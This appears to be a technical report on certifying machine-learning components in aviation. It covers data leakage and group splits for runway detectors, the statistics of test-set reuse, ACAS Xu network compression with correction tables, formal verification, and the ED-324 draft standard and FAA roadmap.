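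| A camera | Known airports seen through a replacement camera | Airports, season |

Runway detection researchers already split their data by group. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* kept all images of a runway together when splitting validation data from training data. Bougacha and colleagues kept whole airports together, which is stricter because parallel runways share their surroundings.

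*Keyline Detection with YOLO* (2026) used real approach images from 95 airports for training, 10 for validation and another 10 for testing. This gives the training data plenty of variety but leaves few airports for testing. A detector that worked at all 10 test airports could still fail at up to 26% of similar airports, at 95% confidence. If it worked at 50 test airports, the limit would fall to 5.8%, but only 55 airports would be left for training.

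The right split depends on how operators will use the system. As Venkat and Anjali point out, tests on recordings shared with the training set and tests on unseen recordings measure different things, and both are legitimate. If an airline will use a detector only at 30 airports and the developer has recorded all of them, splitting by flight is appropriate. If any pilot may use the detector at any runway in the ODD, the developer should split by airport.

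Holding out two conditions at once quickly reduces the usable data. Recordings from 20 airports in four seasons give 80 combinations of airport and season. If the developer tests on five of the airports in winter and excludes those airports and all winter recordings from the training set, 45 combinations remain for training and five for testing. The other 30 can't be used in either set.

Group splits also rely on good records. In the mountain-rescue release, some locations had one code in the training set and another in the test set, so a split by code would have put the same place in both. Under DA-04, EASA requires applicants to trace the origin of their data, which helps provided they record the flight, place and camera for every image.

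### How far scores fall

The cleanest recent comparison comes from Patil, Jain and Krishnan (2026), in *Beyond the Performance Illusion*. They trained a small object detector on three image collections, dividing the development data into training and validation sets in two ways. One split was random. The other kept images from the same video together, where such labels existed, and also used a separate neural network to group similar scenes. They then compared the average precision on each validation set with that on a separate test set.

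| Images | Random split: validation | Random split: test | Grouped split: validation | Grouped split: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone video of cities | 38.0 | 29.1 | 30.6 | 29.2 |
| Wheat fields | 80.0 | 61.5 | 70.0 | 62.5 |
| Blood cells | 92.4 | 85.6 | 87.2 | 87.5 |

For the drone video, the two detectors performed equally well on the test set, but the random split overstated performance by 9 points and the grouped split by only 1.4. Grouping worked less well for the wheat fields. Even the grouped validation score was 7.5 points too high, because the test images came from Asian regions that were absent from the development data, and no split of those data could represent them.

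Venkat and Anjali found a larger drop with a detector for people in thermal drone images. At a threshold intended to give one false alarm per ten images, it detected 32.7% of the people in the published test set, but only 12.3% when they held out whole blocks of images that appeared to come from the same recording. All 39 blocks had images in both the published training and test sets. However, they chose some of the detector's settings using images that later served as test data, and they inferred the blocks from image numbers instead of flight logs. They therefore call the comparison exploratory and do not attribute the whole drop to leakage.

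Shulman (2026), in *How Much Do RF Drone Benchmarks Overstate?*, uses a simulation to explain how such a drop can happen. Each recording had its own background pattern, unrelated to the correct answer, and no classifier could be right on more than about 65% of the data from new recordings. When the background pattern was strong and the data were split at random, the classifier scored almost 100%, because it identified each recording by its background and gave the answer it had learned for that recording. When Shulman held out whole recordings for testing, it scored about 50%, no better than guessing.

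Shulman then tried to tell two types of drone apart by their radio signals. The score fell from 0.74 with a random split to 0.46, about chance level, with whole recordings held out. Shulman had only four recordings of each type, so the 0.46 is imprecise, and another analysis in the same paper gives 0.52. Detecting whether any drone was present still seemed to work under the stricter test, but the data included only one recording without a drone, so Shulman could not remove the leakage from that comparison.

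None of these experiments involved runway detection, so their figures can't serve as correction factors for it. The closest evidence is from Daedalean's landing system, whose median error was 11 times larger on unfamiliar runways than on random images from familiar approaches.

Developers need to deal with dependence between training and test data, and also with dependence among the images within the test set, which splitting by recording does not remove. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), a study of laser-based object detection for cars, separates the two problems. It compares a split by frame with a split by recorded sequence, and adds a third run that splits by sequence but still counts every frame as an independent result.

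### What it costs to reuse a test set

EASA warns that an applicant who changes the data or the training settings after a poor test result may need a new test set. It does not say when the old one becomes unusable, but statistics can partly answer that question.

Suppose a runway detector must fail on fewer than 0.1% of landings, and passes if it has no failures in n independent landings. For one frozen detector and 95% confidence, the zero-failure rule gives n = ln(20)/0.001, or about 3,000 landings. (The 20 is 1/δ, with δ = 0.05.)

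Now suppose the developer builds 20 detectors in advance, tests them all on the same landings and installs one that passes. As in the earlier bound for the best of k candidates, ln(1/δ) becomes ln(k/δ), so

n = ln(400) / 0.001 ≈ 6,000 landings

The developer needs only twice as many landings to choose among 20 detectors. Even a thousand detectors would need only about 9,900.

This calculation assumes that the developer chose all the detectors before seeing any test results. Adapting the model to those results can inflate its test score much more. In *The reusable holdout* (2015), Cynthia Dwork and colleagues simulated data with random labels, so no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%. When they used the same held-out data to select the inputs and to score the classifier, its accuracy appeared to be about 63%.

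The number of test landings needed depends on how much the developer learns from each test. If the developer learns only that a detector failed, that result can lead to only one next detector. The sequence of up to 20 detectors is then effectively fixed in advance, and 6,000 landings are still enough. If the developer instead sees a score with 100 possible values, there are up to 100 possible second detectors, 10,000 possible third ones and 10³⁸ possible twentieth ones. A guarantee that covers them all takes about 90,500 landings. A developer who can examine every failed landing learns far more than a score, and this method then gives no useful guarantee.

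These are worst cases, and ordinary reuse may do less harm. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, a collection of photographs that researchers had used for years to compare models. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new test set, but the models that had done best on the old one generally still did best. They concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that reuse was not the main cause of the drop. This supports using a reused test set to rank models, but a safety case relies on the error rate itself.

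Using a new test set after each failure prevents the developer from adapting to the test, but a detector can still pass by luck. A detector that fails on exactly 0.1% of landings has about a 5% chance of passing one test of 3,000 landings. Over 20 fresh tests, its chance of passing at least once is 64%. An authority should therefore ask how many attempts came before the successful one. One remedy is to halve the allowed chance of a lucky pass at each attempt, starting at 2.5%, so that the total never exceeds 5%. The first three tests would then need about 3,700, 4,400 and 5,100 landings.

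The developer can also end up reusing the test data in the second evaluation, after the model is converted for the aircraft. If the converted model does badly and the developer tries different conversion settings until the score recovers, the developer is adapting those settings to the test data.

### Who should hold the test data

These figures are a good reason to keep the test data away from the team that trains the model. If someone else holds the data and reports only whether each detector passed, 6,000 landings are enough for 20 attempts. Using fresh data for every attempt could take 120,000 landings to reach the same overall confidence.

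EASA does not specify in DM-06 or DM-07-5 who should hold the test set. It also applies "independence" to people, meaning a separation of responsibilities that ensures an objective evaluation, and at some assurance levels it expects applicants to satisfy certain objectives "with independence". But having a second engineer run the test would not make the data independent if the training team had already examined the images. EASA expects to refine its data requirements as industry standards develop, including ED-324, which SAE and EUROCAE are drafting. A rule on access to test data would be a useful addition.

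A separate team also has to know how to recognize leakage. *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* (2026) reports interviews with people who develop perception systems for cars. One described pooling images from several vehicles and splitting them at random, 70% for training and 30% for validation. The design and verification groups said they had never encountered leakage. There may have been none, but a verification team is unlikely to notice leakage if it receives data already divided into sets.

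An outside laboratory or the authority would be even more independent. Either could choose the airports and keep the recordings sealed, but neither could use the same images for every applicant, because each applicant has its own camera.

Engineers need to study failures to correct them, which they cannot do while the test data is sealed. They can prepare several sealed test sets at the start and open one completely after each failed test, then study it and add it to the training data. Releasing only the failed landings and reusing the rest would not work, because the remaining landings would be those that an earlier detector handled well.

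Sealing the test set does not keep it independent of the training data if the model's supplier had already trained it on similar images. EASA does not apply DM-06 to off-the-shelf models, since the applicant only has to prepare a test set. The applicant may not know which images the supplier used, and photographs collected from the internet could easily include the test airports. If the test flights are recorded after the supplier releases the model, the test images themselves cannot have been in the training data, but the supplier may still have trained the model on earlier pictures of the same airports.

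### When synthetic test data is acceptable

EASA prefers real test data but makes one exception, for surrogate models, which imitate a slower calculation such as a detailed engine simulation. Their test set may come entirely from a high-fidelity model. The fatigue-life networks described earlier are a similar case.

The exception makes sense because the calculation supplies the correct answers. The developer can freeze the network, draw new inputs at random and run the calculation on them, so producing a new, independent test set after a failure takes only computing time. The developer still has to show separately that the calculation matches the real aircraft.

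A flight simulator can produce any number of new runway images, but the same software renders them all. Splitting the images by airport doesn't change this, so it could not have revealed the weakness of the X-Plane detector that Bougacha and colleagues trained. A developer with several image sources can also keep one out of training and use it for testing.

Synthetic images are more useful for finding failures than for measuring how often they occur. They can show situations that would be too dangerous for a pilot to fly. If a detector fails in a simulated steep bank close to the ground, engineers should investigate. But they should leave the result out of the average used for a test-set bound, because they chose the case instead of sampling it from operation.

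## Collision avoidance tables: checking every input instead of sampling

A collision-avoidance system takes only a few numbers as input, such as the distance and direction of another aircraft. Engineers have already calculated the right response to millions of combinations of these numbers, so a developer who trains a neural network to give the same responses can check it against every one of them instead of estimating its error from a sample. This isn't possible for a runway camera, because nobody can list every image it might take.

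### Tables too large for the aircraft

The Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) is a family of systems that tell a pilot or autopilot how to avoid another aircraft. ACAS Xa, the planned successor to the system on today's airliners, gives vertical advisories such as "do not climb". ACAS Xu, for drones, adds five horizontal advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, strong left, weak right and strong right.

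Designers model an encounter as a Markov decision process, in which each action changes the situation partly by chance. A computer solves the model in advance and stores a penalty for every advisory at each point on a grid of situations. In flight, the system looks up the current situation about once a second and picks the advisory with the lowest penalty.

The tables are large because every extra variable multiplies the number of grid points. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) describes a horizontal grid with 10 values for the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, 41 for distance, 39 for each of two angles and 12 for each aircraft's speed. This grid has about 90 million points, and ACAS Xu has a separate 944 MB table for each of the five possible previous advisories. Christensen and colleagues say the tables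 need at least 4 GiB of memory, while the latest versions of one flight management computer have 512 MB.

A neural network can compress the tables because neighboring situations usually call for the same advisory. The best-known version uses 45 small networks and takes up about 2.4 MB. MLEAP examined this design. Boniol and colleagues compared five of these networks with the tables. The networks matched the tables in 92% to 99% of the situations where the table's advisory is "clear of conflict", but in only 57% to 70% of those where it is a turn. The networks approximate an early prototype of ACAS Xu, so some of the disagreement may come from later changes to the tables.

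Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analyzed whole encounters instead of single advisories. They assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows every advisory instantly, and an intruder that flies straight, and still found the network version unsafe.

### Storing the mistakes

A table of right answers makes these errors unusually easy to correct. Pagetti (2022), in slides for the French certification group DEEL, called ACAS Xu the "simplest situation", a surrogate model with "golden truth". The group's design keeps the network and a small part of the table:

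1. The developer trains the network on the entire table.
2. The developer compares the network's advisories with the table's throughout the input space.
3. Wherever they disagree, the developer copies the table's answer into a correction table, which the designers call a safety net.
4. In flight, the system checks the correction table first and uses the network only if the current situation is not there.

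The network's accuracy then affects only the size of the correction table. If the network were wrong on every input, the system would still be safe, but the table would need an entry for each one.

In *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (2021), Damour, De Grancey and colleagues used networks that matched the table about 95% of the time. To find the disagreements, they divided the input space into boxes with table entries at the corners. A network passes a box if every advisory it gives inside the box also appears at one of the corners. In 87% of the boxes, all the corners had the same advisory, so only that advisory was acceptable. In the rest, which lie on the boundaries between advisories, two or more were acceptable.

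No test can cover the infinitely many points in a box, so the team used software that proves properties of networks. A fast tool, DeepPoly, calculates a range that is certain to contain the network's outputs but may be wider than the true range. If this range allows only acceptable advisories, the box passes. DeepPoly took about 15 minutes, and slower, exact tools then took 48 to 63 hours for the boxes it left undecided.

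The team checked only 304,000 boxes because it fixed both aircraft's speeds and assumed that the aircraft had already lost vertical separation. It argued that the chosen speeds were the worst case most of the time. The full input space has about 36.8 billion boxes. At the same rate per box, the exact tools would need more than 600 years to check them all, although many computers could share the work.

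### Checking 38 million grid points

In August 2026, Christensen and colleagues at DLR published a version that checks only the grid points, running the network once per point. They used HCAS and VCAS, simplified open-source systems for horizontal and vertical avoidance.

| | Horizontal (HCAS) | Vertical (VCAS) |
|---|---|---|
| Subsystems, each with its own network | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per subsystem | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
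| Average share that the network gets right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the correction tables | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Combined size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

Both systems are much smaller than the 4 GiB of the real ACAS Xu tables, but the comparison is misleading because those tables cover more situations than HCAS and store a score for every advisory, whereas DLR's networks only pick the best one. A plain list with one byte per grid point would need 2.1 MiB for HCAS and 34.8 MiB for VCAS, less than the networks and correction tables combined. The correction tables are large because each entry uses 210 to 280 bytes. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a compact format would reduce the vertical system to about 20 MiB, but a plain list with two advisories per byte would still be slightly smaller.

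Boniol and colleagues compressed the ACAS Xu tables with binary decision diagrams instead of a neural network. These diagrams are flow charts of yes-or-no questions about the input, with identical branches merged. Each diagram gives exactly the table's advisory at every grid point and takes up 1.8 to 2.8 MB, compared with about 90 MB for a plain list of one table's advisories. Like DLR's networks, the diagrams discard the costs, which ACAS Xu needs when it has to avoid several aircraft at once.

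### What a gap of zero means

Let w(x) be the share of operation at grid point x, and let e(x) be 1 if the system gives the wrong advisory there and 0 otherwise. The expected error is

R = Σ w(x) × e(x)

With the correction table in place, every e(x) is zero, so R is zero whatever the weights are. The developer does not need i.i.d. data, a confidence level or any knowledge of how often each situation occurs. Christensen and colleagues describe the generalization gap as "identically zero by construction" and argue that this is stronger than the quantifiable bound EASA requests in LM-04.

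The network was trained, validated and tested on the whole table. This is reasonable here because the developer wants the network to memorize the table, and there are no unseen grid points on which it could fail. The same choice would be a serious mistake for a runway detector.

Repeating the check on all 38.6 million grid points would take about half an hour at the speed of DLR's workstation. Rounding on an aircraft processor might change some advisories, so the developer could repeat the check there. If that processor were 100 times slower, the check would take about two days.

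### Between the grid points

The argument is sound for the grid points, but real encounters happen between them. DLR's system rounds each measured situation to the nearest grid point. The horizontal grid has angles in steps of 9 degrees, so rounding can change an intruder's direction by up to 4.5 degrees. At a distance of 21,000 feet, that moves its apparent position sideways by about 1,650 feet.

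It is unclear how much DLR's rounding changes the advice. According to Christensen and colleagues, the original table-based systems interpolate between the costs at surrounding grid points, so rounding could produce a different advisory. Boniol and colleagues write that ACAS Xu uses the nearest grid point, in which case the rounding would add no new error. An applicant would have to check the ACAS Xu standard to determine which method applies.

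The boxes of Damour and colleagues do cover the space between grid points. For networks with a continuous output, Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, suggests analyzing how steeply the output can change. Suppose that a network has one input and its error at the grid points is at most e. If the network's output changes by at most L per unit of input, the correct output by at most M, and the grid points are h apart, then

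error anywhere ≤ e + (L + M) × h/2

because no input is more than h/2 from a grid point. With an error of 2 at the grid points, slopes of 0.01 per foot and a spacing of 100 feet, the error is at most 3 everywhere. This works less well for ACAS Xu, because Damour and colleagues found that its costs jump from 0 to 15,000 over short distances.

*Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods* (Clavière, 2025) describes a more flexible method from Collins Aerospace. The method divides the input space into regions, tries to prove that the error stays below a threshold throughout each one, and splits any region where the proof fails.

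### The real system and its table

HCAS fixes both aircraft's speeds at 200 feet per second (about 118 knots), while the ACAS Xu standard covers speeds up to 600 knots. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a full-scale horizontal subsystem would have 1.2 billion grid points, about 22,000 times as many as in their study. If the networks were still wrong at 0.35% of those points and each correction took 21 bytes, 40 subsystems would need about 3.5 GB for corrections alone. Packing the corrections more tightly would reduce this, but the published sizes do not show that the design would fit on an aircraft, and Christensen and colleagues do not claim that they do.

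A network that matches the table perfectly also reproduces any faults in it. Boniol and colleagues checked the ACAS Xu tables for ten safety properties that other researchers had proposed for the networks, and four of the properties failed in at least one table. They leave open whether the tables are at fault or the properties are too strict.

Even a full-scale version might need a higher assurance level than EASA initially allows for supervised networks, because wrong advice could cause a collision. Cofer proposes allowing networks up to level A if they have only a few well-defined inputs, "not images", and the applicant can use proofs or extremely dense testing to justify the absence of unintended behavior.

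### Why camera images are different

The number of possible 128 by 128 pixel grayscale images with 256 levels of brightness has more than 39,000 digits. Most of these images are noise that no camera would record, but nobody can write a rule that separates the noise from real scenes. In *CAMUS*, Girard-Satabin, Charpiat and colleagues give this as a main reason formal verification of perception has made so little progress.

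Networks that process camera images can also be too large for formal verification. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) puts the practical limit at a few thousand neurons. DLR's networks have 300 or 500 neurons in their hidden layers, but Cheng, Huang and colleagues note in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* that networks for camera images can have millions.

A simulator can supply the right answers because the runway's position is set in the simulation, and Girard-Satabin and colleagues propose using simulators to write formal specifications. But with 40 values for each of the six position and orientation parameters, one runway in one kind of light would produce about 4.1 billion images. Even a perfect result would apply only to that simulator's images. The developer also could not correct the network's errors with a table indexed by position, because the network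 is supposed to find the aircraft's position.

### What formal methods can cover

EASA and Collins Aerospace studied mathematical proofs for a wider range of networks in the project Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance (ForMuLA), which reported in April 2023. According to EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, formal methods can help assess a model's stability, robustness and compliance with intended behavior, but the tools need further development to handle large models. The project's example was a network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings for maintenance on the ground.

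*Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (2023) mathematically defines two requirements for such an estimator. Stability means a small change in the input causes only a small change in the estimate. Monotonicity means the estimate moves in only one direction as an input rises so, for example, more vibration never lengthens the predicted life.

Neither property shows that the estimate is right. A network that predicted 1,000 hours for every bearing would have both properties but be useless. No table of true lifetimes exists to compare the estimates with, so the developer still needs test data to measure the network's error.

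ForMuLA also used chi-squared and similar tests to check whether the data followed the specified distributions. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, report that data could fail these tests even when they looked like a good match. For simulated HCAS and VCAS encounters, they found the chi-squared test unsuitable for large data sets and turned to other measures, including the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

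D = Σ P × ln(P/Q)

Here P is the expected share of the data in each bin and Q is the observed share. For the earlier example of 1,000 images sorted by brightness, which failed the chi-squared test, D is only about 0.008. Stefani and colleagues rate values below 0.05 as excellent. Multiplying every count by 100 would leave D unchanged, so D measures the size of the mismatch and does not penalize large data sets. The 0.05 threshold is their own guideline, since EASA has not set one.

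A developer who can prove a network correct in only part of its ODD can still combine the proof with a statistical bound. *Tightening the Evaluation of PAC Bounds Using Formal Verification Results* (2024) shows in theory how this tightens the bound, but leaves practical use to future work. In a simple version, if the proof covers a share v of operation, then

R ≤ (1 − v) × R_rest

where R_rest is the limit on the error in the remainder. If the proof covers 90% of operation and a test-set bound limits the error elsewhere to 3%, the overall error is at most 0.3%. To use this formula, the developer has to know v, and that again requires data on how often each situation occurs in operation.

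## The SAE and EUROCAE draft standard and the FAA roadmap

SAE and EUROCAE's joint standard for machine learning, ARP6983/ED-324, was still a draft in October 2026. Public descriptions of it mention performance thresholds but do not specify whether applicants will need a generalization bound. The FAA has published a roadmap of principles and, for now, agrees with each applicant separately on what evidence to provide.

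### The joint committee and the scope of its draft

SAE's committee G-34 and EUROCAE's working group WG-114 began working together in June 2019, according to EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Their members come from industry, aviation authorities and universities. In April 2021 they published their statement of concerns about using existing standards for learned models. The main concerns, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, are that training data may have gaps, developers may miss unintended behavior, and people may be unable to interpret the results. Another is that engineers describe a model's performance in probabilities, while the conventional systems around it are deterministic.

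SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides for an FAA meeting in August 2025, describes the seventh draft of the standard. It covers equipment on crewed and uncrewed aircraft and in air traffic management. The first issue has several limits:

- It applies only to supervised models that stay fixed in service.
- The highest assurance level is C, or the air traffic levels AL 3 and SWAL 2.
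- It leaves out information security and human factors, which now have their own subgroups.

Applicants still begin with the usual hazard assessment, and if it requires level A or B, they cannot use the standard. A second issue of the standard will cover more techniques, such as reinforcement learning.

For airborne equipment, the draft standard's limit on supervised learning matches the one in EASA's 2024 concept paper. But EASA also allows unsupervised models at level D, so an applicant with such a model would have to meet EASA's objectives without a matching industry standard.

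### From the aircraft to the data set

The draft uses the same idea of a machine learning constituent as EASA and covers only that layer. Conventional standards still apply above and below it: ARP4754 for the system, DO-178C for software and DO-254 for electronic hardware.

A constituent can contain several items or be part of one. For example, a vision network on its own chip, with separate software to crop the images, would form a constituent with at least two items. A small network inside a larger navigation program would be part of a single software item.

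*Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (2024) describes how requirements pass through this layer. The developer first derives the constituent's ODD from the whole system's ODD, then uses it to specify the data set. For instance, if a landing system must work in visibility of 4 kilometers, the constituent's ODD might give the resulting range of image contrast, and the data set would need images across that range. After training, the developer writes one or more "ML Model Item Descriptions", which engineers use to implement the model in software or hardware.

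According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the draft follows a W-shaped process similar to EASA's, in which applicants verify the data sets as well as the model. Applicants must wait until after integration to check that the implemented model still performs like the trained one, because no single item may contain the whole model.

### Thresholds without a stated confidence

In their slides, SAE International and EUROCAE call safety in machine learning "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". They also describe a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified, or incorrect and not qualified. A detector that misses 2% of runways can be correct only if its requirements allow that error rate. The important decisions are therefore where to set the threshold and how to show that the model meets it.

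It is not publicly settled whether an applicant will have to provide a generalization bound, a test result with a confidence level, or a test result alone. Bezzecchi and colleagues mention neither bounds nor confidence levels in their outline of the draft's processes. The emphasis on thresholds suggests that applicants will mainly compare test results with required values.

A threshold without a confidence level would be a weak requirement, because a developer whose detector falls short of the threshold would have a better chance of passing with a small test set. Suppose a detector may be wrong on at most 3% of images, but its true error rate is 4%. On 200 independent images, it passes if it makes no more than six errors, which happens about 31% of the time. On 15,000 images, it has practically no chance of passing.

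Requiring 95% confidence that the error is below 3% would remove this advantage. To pass, the detector could then make at most one error in 200 images, and one with a true error rate of 4% would pass about 0.3% of the time. But a good detector with a true error rate of 1% would pass only 40% of the time, so its developer would have a reason to collect more images.

If the final standard does not require bounds, EASA will have to decide whether following it is enough to meet the agency's own objectives. The agency could accept the standard and ask for bounds separately.

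### A moving publication date

SAE's first ballot on the draft ended on 7 April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE then opened the draft to public comment from 1 August to mid-September, according to its *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). EUROCAE reports that this consultation also drew extensive comments and that EASA cited the draft in its rulemaking proposal, NPA 2025-07.

| Date of the statement | Expected publication |
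|---|---|
| June 2024 | Second quarter of 2025 |
| Mid-2025 | 31 December 2025 |
| August 2025 | June 2026 |
| EUROCAE's annual report, 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
| October 2026 | 31 December 2026 |

The last date comes from the working group's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence*, which still listed ED-324 as a draft. The committee had also planned to publish worked use cases in the second quarter of 2026, but EUROCAE now gives their date as 30 June 2027. That delay may matter almost as much to applicants, because the examples could show how large a test set the committee considers adequate.

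The working title has also become narrower. In August 2025, EUROCAE described ED-324 as a standard for products "implementing AI". It now describes ED-324 as a standard for systems and equipment "implemented with Machine Learning".

EASA was already worried in 2025 that the standard would arrive too late for its rulemaking, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues. The agency also set conditions for recognizing the standard, including that the standard continue to cover both aircraft and air traffic systems and reflect experience from a wide range of projects.

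### The FAA roadmap

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, signed in July 2024, sets out a strategy without detailed certification requirements. It divides AI into "learned" systems, which stay fixed in operation, and "learning" systems, which keep changing.

The FAA expects its existing regulations to be adequate for learned systems. Those regulations require equipment to perform its intended function and applicants to reduce the risk from failures to an acceptable level. A developer may collect data in service and train a new version, but must assure that version's safety before releasing it. This is impossible for learning systems, because the model changes too often for anyone to qualify each version. The FAA suggests that these systems may need active monitoring or repeated certification, and treats them as a subject for research.

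The FAA also wants to introduce AI step by step, starting where failures do little harm. It sees small drones and experimental aircraft as good places to gain experience. On a large passenger airplane, level D normally applies to systems whose failure would have Minor effects. The FAA says the same level may be appropriate on a small drone even for a system whose failure could lead to loss of control.

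The FAA doubts that a single guideline requiring one type of evidence would work for every AI application. It therefore uses issue papers, which record how one applicant will comply, and plans to develop general guidance from that experience later. In 2024, it thought that it and other authorities might be able to agree on methods for highly critical learned systems in three to five years.

For cases where the usual methods do not fit, the FAA and NASA are exploring a framework called Overarching Properties. The applicant argues that a system has three:

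- **Intent:** the specified behavior is what the users need.
- **Correctness:** the system does what the specification requires under the expected conditions.
- **Innocuity:** anything else the system does is acceptably safe.

The FAA considers innocuity the hardest property to show for AI. For a runway detector, the applicant would have to argue about how the detector behaves on scenes that nobody thought to specify, and a small average error on test images would not be enough.

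In its roadmap, the FAA expects designers to consider the full range of operating conditions over a product's life and calls for extensive stress testing. But it sets no sample size or confidence level and does not ask for a generalization bound. It lists a deeper understanding of generalization among the topics for further research.

The FAA planned two draft policy documents for late 2024, one telling applicants to disclose their use of AI early and the other listing points to discuss with the agency. Papers setting out stable policy for particular uses were due in early 2026. It is unclear whether the FAA has issued any of these documents. Its page *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment*, updated on 28 September 2026, listed no drafts, but the FAA could have issued some earlier.

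### Error, confidence and data in FAA meetings

The FAA has been more specific in meetings with industry. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA expects applicants to set requirements for six characteristics of a model: precision, behavior, expected error, level of confidence, sensitivity to small input changes, and data completeness. Applicants then have to show that the deployed system meets these requirements.

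"Expected error" is close to R in the bounds discussed earlier. "Level of confidence" is less clear. Its reported definition, a statistical assessment of how good the model's output is, could refer to the confidence in an error estimate or to the confidence that a network outputs with each answer. In the first case, a test-set bound would supply both quantities, and the FAA may be asking for something very similar to EASA's fallback without using the term "generalization bound".

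The reported definition of behavior is also awkward because it treats any output as "intended" if the input is inside the ODD and "unintended" if it is outside. Under this definition, a detector that mistakes a taxiway for a runway in clear daylight would show intended behavior, so the applicant needs the expected-error requirement to limit such mistakes.

Data completeness means that the developer's data cover the range of valid inputs. Pham (2025), in *Taxonomy of Machine Learning, and its Role in Developing AI Systems*, adds that the distribution also matters, because oversampling one part of the ODD can shift the model or bias an analysis. Pham works in the FAA's office of senior technical experts but presented the slides as an engineering perspective, not policy.

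The FAA has already used the issue-paper process for a neural network from Collins Aerospace. The network recommends a cruising altitude and replaces an algorithm that needs more computation. Pilots decide whether to follow the advice, and the function is at level D. Collins submitted a description of the network and its ODD, the training data and methods, and the test results. The FAA and Collins then agreed on a means of compliance, which the FAA approved in an issue paper.

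Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, do not report the error rate or the number of test cases. The example is also statistically easy, because the original algorithm can supply as many correct answers as the developer needs. The agreement is therefore a useful precedent for networks that imitate a calculation, but it is much weaker evidence of how the FAA would judge a runway detector.

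### Judging the process or the finished model

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA's main concern about ED-324 is that it emphasizes the development process over the evaluation of the deployed product. Pham similarly argues that verification should not depend on how the developer chose to build an item, because the item's requirements come from the system and would be the same for hand-written software.

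A test-set bound supports the FAA's view, because it applies to a frozen model however the developer trained it.

An authority cannot confirm by testing the finished model that the test data were independent of the training data. It needs to know which data the developer used and how often the developer consulted the test set. ED-324's data management process could provide records of both.

The two approaches are therefore complementary, and neither can replace the other. Process records can show that the test was fair, and the test can show how well the model performs.

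| | EASA concept paper (2024) | Draft ED-324 / ARP6983 | FAA approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Objectives with suggested methods | Industry process standard | Principles, then project-specific agreements |
| Initial limit | C for supervised learning, D for unsupervised | C, supervised only | No fixed limit, but low-criticality functions first |
| Models that learn in service | Excluded | Excluded from first issue | Research topic |
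| Evidence of generalization | Bounds and test results | Performance at thresholds; need for a bound unclear | Expected error and confidence, according to industry |

Unless the two authorities agree, a manufacturer may have to prepare two sets of evidence for the same product. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for three manufacturers, want both authorities to accept ED-324 once it is ready and to use their existing agreement on recognizing each other's certification findings. In the meantime, an applicant is probably safest collecting evidence that satisfies the stricter authority on each point. A large, independent test set would be useful to both authorities.

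US organizations also disagree about how much new guidance AI needs. In its *Policy Principles for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Within Aviation*, the Aerospace Industries Association, which represents US manufacturers, argues that regulators should assess the whole system and not regulate the model itself. It also opposes stricter safety requirements for AI than for conventional systems with the same risk. Holding both to the same allowable failure rate is reasonable, but showing that a neural network meets it may require different evidence, since structural coverage is almost useless for a network.

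By contrast, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a research report in the US Department of Transportation's library, recommends new standards and certification processes specifically for AI. Its recommendations are not FAA policy.

### Using existing standards at level D

Another approach is to design the system so that a neural network can meet existing standards. DO-178C has 62 objectives for level C software and 26 for level D. The objectives dropped at level D include structural coverage and tracing detailed requirements to code, which are among the hardest to apply to a network.

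*Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) reviews the level D objectives and concludes that a network can meet them if the developer follows a suitable workflow. One difficult objective requires a "parameter data item file", a file of values that the program loads, to be correct and complete. Engineers can check a short list of settings, but according to the paper, they cannot check a large model's weights this way. The paper instead relies on conventional tests of the high-level requirements to verify the model's function.

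This fits the FAA's plan to start with guidance on applying existing standards to low-criticality networks. It also means that a simple pilot aid doesn't have to wait years for a committee to finish a new standard.

DO-178C was not written to measure an error rate, which is a weakness when it is applied to a neural network. Engineers testing hand-written code can choose a few values from each range of inputs, because the same instructions usually handle the whole range. With a neural network, two images that look alike to a person can give different results. If a network meets a requirement on all 50 test images, its true error rate could still be as high as 5.8%, at 95% confidence. The applicant should therefore add a statistical test even if no level D objective requires one.

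### Two networks for a runway sign classifier

In *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023), Dmitriev and colleagues extended this approach to level C. Their system uses cameras and neural networks to find and identify airport signs. An earlier version, designed for level D, had one network. For level C, they used two dissimilar networks and added data management methods specific to machine learning.

The second network helps because ARP4754 allows designers, under certain conditions, to build a level C function from two independent items developed to level D. Neither network then has to meet the most troublesome level C software objectives.

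EASA's concept paper does not allow such a reduction for items inside a machine learning constituent. If both networks belong to one constituent, the design that in principle avoids the level C objectives would still have to meet them in Europe. EASA's caution is reasonable, because dissimilar networks may make the same mistakes if their training data are similar.

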